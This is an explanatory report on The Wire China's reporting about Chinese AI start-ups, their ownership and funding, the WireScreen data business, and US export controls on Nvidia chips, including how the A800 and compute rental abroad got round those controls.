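# The Wire China's reporting on Chinese AI companies and large language models

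## What The Wire China is and how it reports on AI

The Wire China is a weekly online magazine about Chinese business and its reach into the rest of the world. David Barboza, a longtime China correspondent for *The New York Times*, founded the magazine, which published its first issue in April 2020. It now reports regularly on artificial intelligence, covering the companies that build Chinese AI models, the people and funds that own those companies, and the American effort to keep them from getting advanced chips.

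A few terms recur in that coverage. A large language model, or LLM, is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. MERICS, a German research institute on China, counts ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022, as the first publicly available tool built on an LLM. Chinese examples include DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie. An open-weight model lets anyone download and adapt its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The magazine usually calls such models "open-source". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model, and it comes mostly from specialised chips such as those of the American company Nvidia. Export controls are the US rules that ban the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China or require a licence for it. They are the subject of the magazine's "The AI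 Lockout" and of much of its other chip reporting. Some of the rules work through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that can receive American technology only under licence.

### From a Pulitzer investigation to a magazine

Barboza joined the *Times* in 1997, began reporting from Shanghai in 2004 and ran the bureau there from 2008 to 2015. He won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for international reporting for exposing corruption that included "billions in secret wealth owned by relatives of the prime minister", Wen Jiabao. Much of the evidence came from company registrations. A Chinese company's registration names its shareholders, some of which are companies with registrations of their own, so a reporter who follows the chain of ownership may find an official's family. Mathew Scott notes in *A Rare Gem* (2023), a profile for the magazine of Hong Kong's press club, that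 business reporters elsewhere had long worked this way, but the foreign press in China had only recently started to. China blocked the websites of the *Times* and Bloomberg after such stories, but people abroad could still get the records.

In *A News Startup Focuses on Making a Business out of Reporting on China* (2020), an essay for Nieman Reports, Barboza says the company grew out of years of wondering why newspapers throw away the notes and documents behind their stories. He worked on the idea during a Harvard fellowship in the summer of 2016 and left the *Times* three years later, with money from angel investors and a large part of his own savings. He planned to combine a magazine with a database that its journalists, outside researchers and businesses would all use, and that might in time pay for the journalism. The plan had a commercial side from the start, and Barboza was open about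 it.

When the magazine launched, Talking Biz News reported that two former *Times* editors, Jill Abramson and Lawrence Ingrassia, had joined the board. Barboza told the site he wanted in-depth journalism "backed up with documents". The Wire China asks writers to do at least 25 interviews, ideally, before they write a cover story. It also discourages anonymous sources and prints links and footnotes so readers can see where the information came from.

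### WireScreen

The database became WireScreen, a business that sells information on Chinese companies. WireScreen's *About Us* gives 2019 as the founding year and lists Barboza, the chief executive, and Lynn Zhang, the chief operating officer and a former private-equity financier, as co-founders. The company's staff gather business registrations, shareholder disclosures, court filings, patents and government purchasing notices in the original language and link them, so customers can find in seconds what once took Barboza months.

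One figure this produces is look-through ownership, which appears often in the magazine. Suppose a fund holds 10 percent of an AI start-up, and a city government supplied half the fund's money. The city is not listed on the start-up's share register, but its look-through share is half of 10 percent, or 5 percent. The figure is calculated from filings and measures an economic interest. WireScreen's own researchers caution that it does not establish who holds the voting rights.

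The Wire Digital Inc., a New York company, owns the magazine and WireScreen. Venture capital firms invested after the angel investors. Sequoia Capital's *WireScreen* page dates its partnership with the business to 2020, and Preqin's investment database entry, *The Wire China*, records a $15 million round that Sequoia led in November 2022. WireScreen also names Harpoon Ventures among its backers. HongShan, the Chinese venture firm that split from Sequoia in 2023, holds shares in four of the five start-ups that WireScreen examined in its 2026 report on AI ownership.

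Barboza and Zhang first conceived WireScreen as a tool for financial firms. According to Crossing the Valley's *Ep. 72*, the notes to a podcast with Barboza as a guest, the company then turned first to government buyers, for uses such as export controls, theft of intellectual property and reviews of foreign investment. WireScreen now lists among its customers national security staff in federal agencies, defence contractors and large companies that must comply with sanctions. Its advisers include a former acting assistant secretary of defence and a CIA veteran of more than thirty years. In April 2026 WireScreen announced that it had qualified for a Pentagon marketplace from which defence agencies can buy quickly.

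The magazine's owner therefore has a financial interest in some of the magazine's subjects. WireScreen sells the ability to find hidden owners, military ties and diverted chips, so every prominent article about hidden owners or diverted chips also advertises that ability, whatever the reporter intended. The Wire Digital's *Conflict of Interest Statement* (2024) promises separate employees and management for the two units. The magazine's journalists do not know who WireScreen's customers are, and WireScreen's employees have no influence over coverage. Tom Mitchell, formerly of the *Financial Times*, and Andrew Peaple, formerly of *The Wall Street Journal*, lead the magazine.

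That is a reasonable way to keep salespeople away from editors, but the two units are less separate when it comes to information. The magazine openly uses WireScreen's data, and the podcast notes describe the magazine as a "data quality feedback loop" for the platform. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) also takes its cast of characters from the magazine's 2025 "Who's Who" of Chinese AI.

On June 1, WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced a study of Chinese military purchasing in which more than 540 records named particular chips. Six days later the magazine ran a data feature on 540 military tenders seeking Nvidia chips. The feature almost certainly rests on the same records, so it shouldn't be taken as independent confirmation of the study. This doesn't make the numbers wrong. They come from Chinese public documents that other people can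 look up, and the prospectuses of listed companies offer a separate check. But "according to WireScreen" in a Wire China article should carry about the weight of a company citing its own research department.

Barboza has also commented on Chinese AI as the head of the data business. On June 30, 2026, WireScreen (2026) announced a study of how Tsinghua University in Beijing had bought Nvidia hardware through Chinese suppliers. Barboza argued that the hardware was only part of the matter: "The larger story is the ecosystem behind it." He said that mapping the suppliers and their owners had identified the commercial networks "fueling China's AI ambitions". He also took for granted that advanced hardware "continues to reach" the university, whereas the study found contract awards and drew no conclusion about whether individual deliveries took place. Barboza offered no opinion in the announcement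 on whether China or the United States is ahead in AI.

### The forms AI coverage takes

A weekly issue of The Wire China has five or six pieces. The cover story, of about 3,000 words, is the main reported piece. In the February 9, 2025 issue, it was Noah Berman's "Who's Who", which profiles more than 50 people in Chinese AI. "The Big Picture" is a page of charts and data, often about one company and often drawing on WireScreen. Each issue also includes an interview, such as Evan Peng's in March 2025 with Jeremy Daum, a Yale specialist in Chinese law, about how Beijing regulates AI.

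Outside contributors write the opinion pieces, and the conclusions are their own. In the same February issue, for example, Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND argued that the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek called for smarter export controls. It would be a mistake to attribute that argument to The Wire China.

The Wire China's daily news roundup consists of other outlets' headlines, which are easy to mistake for the magazine's own reporting. At the end of January 2025, for example, the roundup included a *New York Times* report that OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data.

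This report mentions four reporters most often. Eliot Chen writes about chips, smuggling cases and export rules. Noah Berman covers companies and their finances. Rachel Cheung has written about AI at work and in hospitals, and about the contest with the United States. Yi Liu wrote the cover story on Baidu. They are business reporters who cover a wide range of subjects. Berman wrote the cover story on the conviction of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, and Chen wrote one on a synthetic-biology competition.

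The main AI pieces from October 2024 to June 2026 are listed below. The dates come from the newsletters and an outside index of them, Personal Learnings' *The Wire China*. Entries without a title give the subject instead.

- October 13, 2024: "The Cloud Conundrum", cover story (Eliot Chen)
- November 3, 2024: TSMC and Huawei, cover story (Chen and Noah Berman)
- January 19, 2025: "All In", cover profile of Kai-Fu Lee
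- February 9, 2025: "Who's Who: China's AI Industry", cover story (Berman)
- February 16, 2025: Zhipu AI, infographics
- February 23, 2025: DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, Big Picture
- March 30, 2025: "Baidu's Big Bet", cover story (Yi Liu)
- March 30, 2025: "Baichuan's Big Pivot", Big Picture (Berman)
- June 8, 2025: StepFun, company profile
- September 7, 2025: the origins of US chip controls, cover story
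- September 28, 2025: Moonshot AI, company profile
- November 9, 2025: the spread of Chinese AI models, feature
- January 14, 2026: Meta and Manus AI, news analysis (Berman, Chen and Rachel Cheung)
- January 25, 2026: AI and chip listings in Hong Kong, data feature (Berman)
- March 22, 2026: scorecard of the US-China AI race (Cheung)
- April 26, 2026: the Super Micro smuggling case, cover story (Chen)
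- June 7, 2026: AI and Chinese workers, cover story (Cheung)

### Reading it, and reporting it, from outside

Most of this is behind a paywall, and a subscription costs $25 a month or $249 a year. The free Sunday newsletter gives a headline and a sentence or two for each article, and occasionally includes a full piece. Non-subscribers can read only the start of The Wire China's undated survey of the generative AI industry, which cuts off in the second paragraph at the words "large language". The "Who's Who" is a little more accessible because a 2026 report by WireScreen, the sister company, condenses each profile to a line in an appendix.

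When Scott profiled the magazine in 2023, it had no reporters in mainland China, and the authorities there blocked its site, although Barboza thought some readers were getting through. As a matter of policy, the magazine covers China "largely from beyond its borders". In January 2026 it published an interview about the hollowing-out of the foreign press corps in China, and that May it ran a piece on the dwindling number of American correspondents there.

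Technology companies are especially hard to report on this way. Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the *Columbia Journalism Review* in March 2025, "I sometimes joke that Chinese people don't talk." American chief executives announce their successes on television, but Chinese ones lie low because attention is dangerous and an English-language outlet may turn what they say into a story about US-China rivalry. Journalism visas are scarce, and Chinese citizens usually may not work as correspondents for foreign outlets inside the country. So most reporters, including Zhou, work by telephone and by following people online.

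Corporate records help with some of this, since a reporter can read a share register in New York without having to win a source's trust. They answer questions about ownership, money and purchases, but they are much less useful for learning how a laboratory trained its model or why its researchers do what they do. For that, the magazine depends, like everyone else, on published papers and people willing to talk. Zhou's experience with DeepSeek suggests that more people are sometimes willing to talk than expected. After the company's model came out, many of its researchers became very active on X, where they discussed technical problems with people at American companies. Zhou had the impression that they saw their work as a scientific advance, were proud of it and wanted to share it, and she warned against assuming that everyone in Chinese technology is out to beat America.

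## The companies, their people and their owners

In February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek released its R1 model, The Wire China asked whether more Chinese companies might follow DeepSeek. In response, Noah Berman's "Who's Who" listed 52 people, including start-up founders, chief scientists at the big internet companies, chipmakers, professors and officials. Berman compiled the entries from corporate documents, government statements, scholarly articles and press reports, and four outside specialists commented on them.

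Four in five of the 52 have doctorates. About half did graduate work in the West, 16 have worked for Microsoft, and two are women. WireScreen, which re-sorted the list for its 2026 report on AI ownership, also counted five people who work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and 12 who worked at institutions on a US restriction list in February 2025. Most of those who worked for Microsoft had worked at Microsoft Research Asia, which opened in Beijing in 1998. Jiang Daxin spent more than 16 years there before he co-founded the start-up StepFun.

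These figures describe only the people Berman chose for the list. The magazine contrasts the many who have doctorates with American founders such as Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, who dropped out of college. But 16 of the 52 work in universities or state laboratories, where people usually have doctorates in any country. Seven of the ten people WireScreen classes as model builders have doctorates. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, whose success prompted the list, has a master's degree. He is the only person from DeepSeek on the list, so the researchers who built R1 are missing.

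WireScreen got one of its own counts wrong. It reported that seven people on the list belong to the Communist Party, that only one of them works at a restricted institution, and that the two groups "almost never overlap". Berman's list marks two Party members at restricted institutions: Liu Qingfeng, who runs the speech-recognition company iFlytek, and Gao Wen, who directs the state-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory. If Party membership had nothing to do with working at a restricted institution, one would expect an overlap of 1.6 people in a list this size, so an overlap of two is not unusual.

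The list is more useful for tracing connections between particular people. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor, co-founded Zhipu and mentored Yang Zhilin, who later founded Zhipu's rival Moonshot.

### The start-ups

During 2025 the magazine profiled the leading start-ups one at a time. People call them the "AI tigers", but sources differ on how many there are. Berman wrote of six in the "Who's Who", and in July 2025 The Wire China wrote of seven private firms that were each worth over $1 billion that January. WireScreen counted five in August 2026: DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu.

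Berman profiled Moonshot AI for The Wire China in September 2025. Its founder, Yang, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015 and finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years. He also worked at Google and Meta. XLNet, a paper he led on a better way to train language models, has been cited more than 10,000 times. His doctoral adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told Berman that Apple had tried to hire Yang. Yang instead returned to China in 2019, and in 2023 he founded Moonshot with three other Tsinghua graduates, one of whom had played in a rock band with him. The company's Chinese name means "Dark Side of the Moon", after the Pink Floyd album.

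Moonshot launched its Kimi chatbot in October 2023, and by the following spring Kimi could take in two million Chinese characters at a time. Moonshot did not publish the model at first. After DeepSeek's open-weight models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, Kimi lost momentum and Moonshot began publishing its models too. Its engineers say that K2, released that July, relied heavily on DeepSeek's published work, which helped Moonshot catch up. Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher, told Berman that Chinese companies in many industries find it safer to follow a leader once they have seen its approach work.

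K2 was also cheap. Berman reported that Moonshot charged $3.10 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $11.25 for its standard version of ChatGPT. A token is a unit of text equal to about four Latin letters or one Chinese character. Customers pay for both the text they send and the text they get back, so a single figure for each company is only a rough guide to a customer's bill.

At the time of the profile, the data firm PitchBook valued Moonshot at $3.3 billion, a figure that was already old because the company had not raised money since 2024. By October 2026 its valuation was around $50 billion (Kitson, 2026, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*), about 15 times as much. In between, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports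 that demand for K3 strained the company's computing capacity and that Microsoft, Amazon and Google were discussing terms for hosting it.

Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, was the first company in the magazine's series. The Wire China described it as the oldest and largest of China's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth at least $1 billion) and the first to be added to the Entity List. The Commerce Department added it in January 2025. Investors were not deterred when Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. China Money Network reported that its market value was $66 billion by September, compared with the $3 billion given in Berman's "Who's Who". The higher valuation is poor evidence about whether the controls work, because the Entity List doesn't stop a company from selling shares.

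MiniMax, a Shanghai company that makes video tools as well as language models, listed one day after Zhipu. Its founder, Yan Junjie, came from the facial-recognition company SenseTime. In July 2025 The Wire China presented MiniMax as a start-up that hoped both to advance the technology and to make a profit, when many smaller firms were lowering their ambitions and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were spending more on their own models. Turing Post reports that six months later MiniMax's shares rose 109 percent on their first day of trading, valuing the company at more than HK$100 billion, or about $12.8 billion.

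StepFun, also in Shanghai, interested The Wire China because its models handle images and video as well as text. The magazine's June 2025 profile opened with clips from the company's video generator, including one of a Roman statue coming to life. In January 2026 StepFun raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $719 million). According to City News Service, the investors were a mix of state-owned and industrial groups, including Shanghai Guotou, China Life Private Equity and Pudong Venture Capital. StepFun also got a new chairman, Yin Qi, who had been on Berman's list as the head of Megvii, a facial-recognition company on the Entity List.

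Baichuan, by contrast, retreated from general-purpose models to healthcare. It was still one of the tigers when The Wire China examined its changes of leadership and strategy in March 2025, but it is not among WireScreen's five. The "Who's Who" of February 2025 listed its valuation as around $2.75 billion.

Baidu is much older than any of these companies and had put more than $23 billion into AI by early 2025. The Wire China introduced its cover story "Baidu's Big Bet" by asking whether that investment, especially in self-driving cars, could revive a company that no longer ranked alongside Alibaba and Tencent. In June 2026 the US Defense Department added Baidu and Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies.

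### Following the money through the funds

The profiles give founders and valuations but less detail on who owns the companies. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* tries to supply this with look-through ownership, which counts stakes held indirectly through funds. For example, a provincial finance bureau that owns 40 percent of a fund with 10 percent of an AI company has 4 percent of the company. Stakes held through different funds add up, so if the bureau also owns 25 percent of a second fund that holds 4 percent of the company, its total is 5 percent.

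Votes don't multiply this way. The first fund's manager normally votes the whole 10 percent, and the bureau, as a passive investor in the fund, may have no say. Conversely, someone with 51 percent of a firm that owns 51 percent of another has a look-through share of only 26 percent of the second firm, but can probably control both.

The table gives the main figures that WireScreen published in August 2026. They don't all measure the same thing, so the column of founders' holdings is not a ranking.

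| Company | Founders' holding | Government bodies' share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% look-through interest in the Hangzhou company | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | 51.8% of the Beijing company | 18.1% |
| StepFun | 99% of the Chinese company, on a register from before April 2026 | State funds invested in January 2026; no percentage yet |
| MiniMax | 22.7% of the listed group's shares after a July 2026 share sale; 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure |
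| Zhipu | 30.2% of the listed company, held by eight shareholders acting together | 4.9%, plus 3.5% for Tsinghua University |

Tencent has invested in all five companies and Alibaba in three, although both develop competing models of their own. Alibaba is MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent. The number of investments is a poor measure of influence, however. Tencent, for example, reportedly received no voting rights with its investment in DeepSeek.

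### DeepSeek's owner and its new investors

DeepSeek is the best example of why look-through figures are useful. In early 2026 its share register listed Liang as directly holding only 1 percent of the company. He raised his direct holding to 34 percent before the first outside investors arrived, as The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc* reported from Chinese company data. Going by the register alone, he would have seemed a minor shareholder at first and a large minority one later. WireScreen's figure of 81.6 percent also counts what he holds through other entities, and it fits much better with his having founded DeepSeek and paid for it out of High-Flyer, his hedge fund.

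DeepSeek took outside money in June 2026. The Standard described unusual terms, relaying a report by the technology site The Information that Reuters could not immediately verify. Investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, got no voting rights and agreed not to sell for five years. The one exception was a national AI investment fund, which invested in DeepSeek directly, got voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up.

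The evidence for the size of the round is firmer, because Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had to disclose a small indirect investment in DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) established from that filing that DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than 350 billion yuan, including the new money. The investors therefore bought about 14 percent of the company.

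DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in a second round in October, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体). State capital made up 27 percent of the money. Tencent put in 10 billion yuan, the same as in the first round. 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) reported that the battery maker CATL and its chairman doubled their contribution to 10 billion yuan. The chipmakers SMIC and ChangXin Memory also invested.

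WireScreen's figures for DeepSeek are therefore out of date. If Liang bought nothing in the second round, his stake has fallen from 81.6 percent to about 70 percent. The state investors' 27 percent of the new money works out to 4 or 5 percent of the company, many times the 0.28 percent that WireScreen found in August. The two state figures aren't strictly comparable, since "state capital" may include state-owned businesses, which WireScreen counts separately from government bodies. Still, DeepSeek is no longer an example of a company with almost no state money.

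The Information's *Deepseek* coverage put DeepSeek's revenue at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) for the first seven months of 2026. The October valuation is about 750 times annual revenue at that pace, so investors were not paying for current sales. Management had told potential investors that it would put research ahead of short-term commercialisation, according to Fortune (2026).

### What changed at Moonshot

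According to WireScreen, the Beijing company Moonshot had thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. When WireScreen traced those shareholders back to their own investors, it found eighteen government bodies that indirectly held a combined 18.1 percent of Moonshot. The national social security fund had the largest stake, at 7.4 percent, followed by the Shenzhen finance bureau at 2.7 percent. The smallest stakes belonged to district offices, with 0.1 percent each.

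Eleven months earlier, Berman had described the same company differently in a profile for The Wire China. Also using WireScreen's data, he wrote that the founders held the Beijing entity directly, while outside investors put their money in through a Cayman Islands parent company that owned a Hong Kong holding company.

Both descriptions can be right, because the shareholder register changed in between. On May 19, 2026, Yicai Global (2026) relayed a report that several state-owned enterprises had appeared on Moonshot's latest shareholder list. Two days later Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, confirmed some of the names for the state newspaper *China Daily*: the Beijing AI Industry Investment Fund, a fund under the Shanghai Guosheng Group, and the telecoms operator China Mobile. The state press had therefore named state investors in Moonshot three months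 before WireScreen reported that the company "looks entirely private" until one follows the funds. WireScreen mainly added detail, especially about the pension money.

The company's registration has changed since then. It became a joint-stock company on July 29, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记，市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司*, but WireScreen's report, with data from August 6, still gives its old legal name. *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026), from the business news service Yicai (第一财经), reported in mid-August that registered capital had risen from about 1.52 million yuan to 2.24 million. *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026), on the Sina portal (新浪网), reported that it had reached 11.58 million by late September.

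Registered capital is the amount that shareholders formally commit, and it is tiny compared with what Moonshot has raised. The current stakes depend on who took up the increase. The percentages are unchanged if every shareholder took a proportionate part, but Yang's 51.8 percent could have fallen to as low as 7 percent if he took none. The state's 18.1 percent is uncertain for the same reason, so neither figure can be relied on as current.

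### Private or state-owned?

WireScreen concludes that "private or state-owned?" is the wrong question, because founders, big technology companies and the state all have money in these businesses, in different proportions. That seems right about who has invested, but most people who ask the question want to know whether the Chinese government can tell the company what to do, and a more precise breakdown of ownership doesn't answer that.

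The government's 18.1 percent share of Moonshot could easily matter less than the national AI fund's 0.28 percent share of DeepSeek. The fund's stake, bought in DeepSeek's first round, came with a vote, which Tencent's 10 billion yuan investment did not. Two-fifths of the government's share of Moonshot belongs to a pension fund, which holds it through investment vehicles and may want only a return. The 18 government bodies involved are also unlikely to act as one shareholder, since they sit at different levels of government.

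The state can also influence start-ups without owning shares in them. By controlling access to the stock market, Beijing got two of them to reorganise their ownership. In May 2026 Moonshot told its shareholders it would begin dismantling its offshore structure, a decision that Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026) attributes to Beijing's tighter requirements for companies that want to list abroad. StepFun had dismantled its own structure in April, also under regulatory pressure. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told Cheng that state investors also bring computing power and data. A start-up short of chips might value those more than the cash, and ownership percentages don't reflect them.

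The offshore companies are a bigger problem for WireScreen's claims about founders. Chinese filings cover only the Chinese business, while the venture investors' stakes and the founders' foreign holdings are usually in a parent company abroad. StepFun's old Chinese register, for example, listed the founder as holding 99 percent, although Tencent and several venture firms had invested in the group. WireScreen acknowledges this limit in its notes on method, yet it still presents Yang's 51.8 percent of the Beijing company as evidence of "extraordinarily concentrated" founder control. That share doesn't establish that he controls the whole group. Press estimates of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot range from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and Moonshot has never confirmed a figure. At 36 percent, Alibaba alone would hold twice the government bodies' combined share.

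The evidence for founder control is much stronger at MiniMax, where the stock exchange itself designates the weighted votes, and at DeepSeek, if the reported terms are accurate. Moonshot may soon be easier to judge because it has filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, and a public prospectus would show who owns the company that investors are actually buying. Kitson reports that Moonshot is planning to list in the first quarter of 2027.

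## Chips and computing power under US export controls

Chinese start-ups want computing power, among other things, from state investors, and it is scarce in China largely because of US export controls. In late August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia to stop selling the A100, then its most important chip, to Chinese customers. Much broader rules followed in October. Five months later Eliot Chen's *The AI Lockout* (2023), a cover story for The Wire China, argued that China was losing both Nvidia's chips and the software that came with them, which its AI developers also relied on.

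### Why Nvidia was hard to replace

A computer's central processor mostly does calculations one after another, while a graphics processing unit, or GPU, splits a problem into simple tasks and does thousands of them at once. Nvidia developed GPUs to calculate the colour of every pixel on a screen, but they also suit training language models, which is essentially simple arithmetic repeated an enormous number of times.

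Developers divide the work of training a large model among many GPUs. In the simplest arrangement, every chip has a copy of the model and a share of the training data. At each training step, every chip calculates how the parameters should change, then exchanges results with the others so that the copies stay identical. Training speed therefore depends on both how fast the chips calculate and how fast they pass data to each other, known as interconnect bandwidth.

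CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. It lets people use a standard programming language and provides libraries of ready-made code for common tasks. Nvidia has spent more than $10 billion on it since 2006, and code written with it runs only on Nvidia's chips. Hans Mosesmann, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, told Chen that a cancer researcher could start from these libraries instead of hiring 100 to 150 engineers. When one institution uses CUDA, others that run its code need Nvidia chips too. Princeton's researchers, for example, send their biggest jobs to a national computing centre in Texas, which has to buy Nvidia chips to run them.

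That is why Chen thought the software mattered more than the chips. A Chinese company might match the speed of an Nvidia GPU and still lack software comparable to CUDA. Nvidia had been working with China's education ministry on university CUDA courses since 2011, and Fubon Securities, a Taiwanese brokerage, estimated that 95 percent of China's large data centres ran on Nvidia chips. Chen doesn't explain how Fubon arrived at this figure, and it doesn't mean that Nvidia supplied 95 percent of the computing power. A study co-authored by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, provides better evidence. It found that developers had trained most of the Chinese language models it examined on Nvidia chips.

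The word "lockout" was premature, though. By March 2023 Chinese developers had lost access to Nvidia's fastest chips and some of its local support staff, but Nvidia could still sell China gaming chips and the A800, a modified A100, all of which run its CUDA software.

### How the A800 got through

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied its new licence requirement only to chips that met two thresholds. A chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 for computing power. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so a chip that does 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Chen that the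 thresholds were "exactly where the A100 sits".

Chen wrote that the department had to "largely ignore" computing power. The rule did set a threshold for it, but restricted only chips that also met the interconnect threshold, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the interconnect alone. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), later testified to Congress that Nvidia did this by blowing fuses on A100 chips, using features it had designed to cope with manufacturing defects. The resulting A800 had about the same computing power as the A100, but its interconnect was one-third slower, at about 400 gigabytes per second.

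At that speed, data takes 50 percent longer to move. Suppose a training run takes 100 hours on A100s, and the chips spend 10 of those hours waiting for data. On A800s the wait becomes 15 hours and the run takes 105, or 5 percent longer. If the A100s spend 30 hours waiting, the run takes 115 hours on A800s. Engineers can reduce the loss by having the chips calculate while data is moving. A job would take 50 percent longer only if it did nothing but move data. Chen gives no measured slowdown, but these hypothetical figures suggest that the A800 was a fairly good substitute.

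American officials apparently thought so too. Former officials told Allen that by December 2022, three months before Chen's article, it was clear inside the government that sales of the A800 and H800 would undermine the policy. DeepSeek later trained its models on the H800, a similarly modified version of the newer H100.

### Slowed or stopped?

Chen's sources disagreed about how much harm the controls would do. Mosesmann thought the AI boom had come two to three years too early for China: "you've hit an air pocket — you have a problem." Heim doubted the rules would be a deathblow, because computing power has historically mattered most and the A800 still had it. Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who tracks the world's fastest supercomputers, said the work would go more slowly "but you're still going to get it done".

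Mosesmann was talking about keeping up with competitors, while Dongarra's point was about whether a given calculation can be finished. Some analysts told Chen that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. At that rate, the largest runs grow at least eightfold in a year, so a company could complete every job it started and still fall behind.

Ding's study found evidence that researchers who relied on less efficient Chinese chips had cut their training runs short, potentially for lack of money. The reason is uncertain, and the finding is about Chinese chips, not the A800. But lack of money is a plausible explanation, because inefficient chips are expensive to run. Curtis Hillegas, who oversees Princeton's supercomputers, told Chen that buying a system accounts for a third of its cost over three years, and electricity and cooling for the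 rest. On those proportions, a chip that needs twice the power for the same work would be more expensive overall even if it were free.

Dongarra's view has held up better than the idea of a lockout. After DeepSeek's success, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* still recommended controls but concluded that they could "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts.

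### Four years of changing rules

In October 2023 the government closed the gap that had let the A800 through. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect threshold, so any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more for computing power needed a licence, however slow its connections. The bureau also expected buyers to combine larger numbers of smaller chips, so it added a measure called performance density, which compares a chip's computing power with its size. A chip scoring only 1,600 could need a licence if it was dense enough.

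Nvidia responded with the H20, which had less computing power but kept a fast interconnect. In April 2025 the government restricted that chip too. According to a filing by Nvidia (2025), the new licence requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This brought back interconnect speed as a test, which the government had dropped eighteen months earlier. The government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld of Reuters reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the restrictions also applied to AMD's MI308.

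The policy lasted three months before the Trump administration assured Nvidia that H20 shipments could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25 percent, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Applications to sell such chips to China had faced a presumption of denial, but the bureau would now decide them case by case. The chips must score below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold, and meet a separate limit on memory bandwidth. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the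 buyers must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

For several months Beijing was the main obstacle to H200 sales. Brookings' *Ball game's over* reports that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but none had bought an H200 by mid-May because Beijing objected. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). China let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's US licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

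Sales then rose quickly and stopped. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on November 18 that in its third quarter Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, but that it was no longer shipping them. Licensed sales are still formally allowed, but new US rules that month made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips abroad.

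### The ways round the shortage

Chen foresaw that Chinese companies would rent computing power abroad. Two AI companies on the Entity List, iFlytek and SenseTime, were already doing so, and the rules did not forbid it. The renting became a large business. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to large Chinese technology companies.

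Heim had warned in Chen's article that access to rented computers, unlike possession of a chip, can end at any time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule intended to end much of this access. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19 suppliers have needed a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies. The limit is a combined score of 12 million, or about 570 chips at the January ceiling of 21,000. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

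It is too early to tell how well the rule will work. The government was divided over it. The bureau's announcement describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told *The Wall Street Journal* that this meant the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

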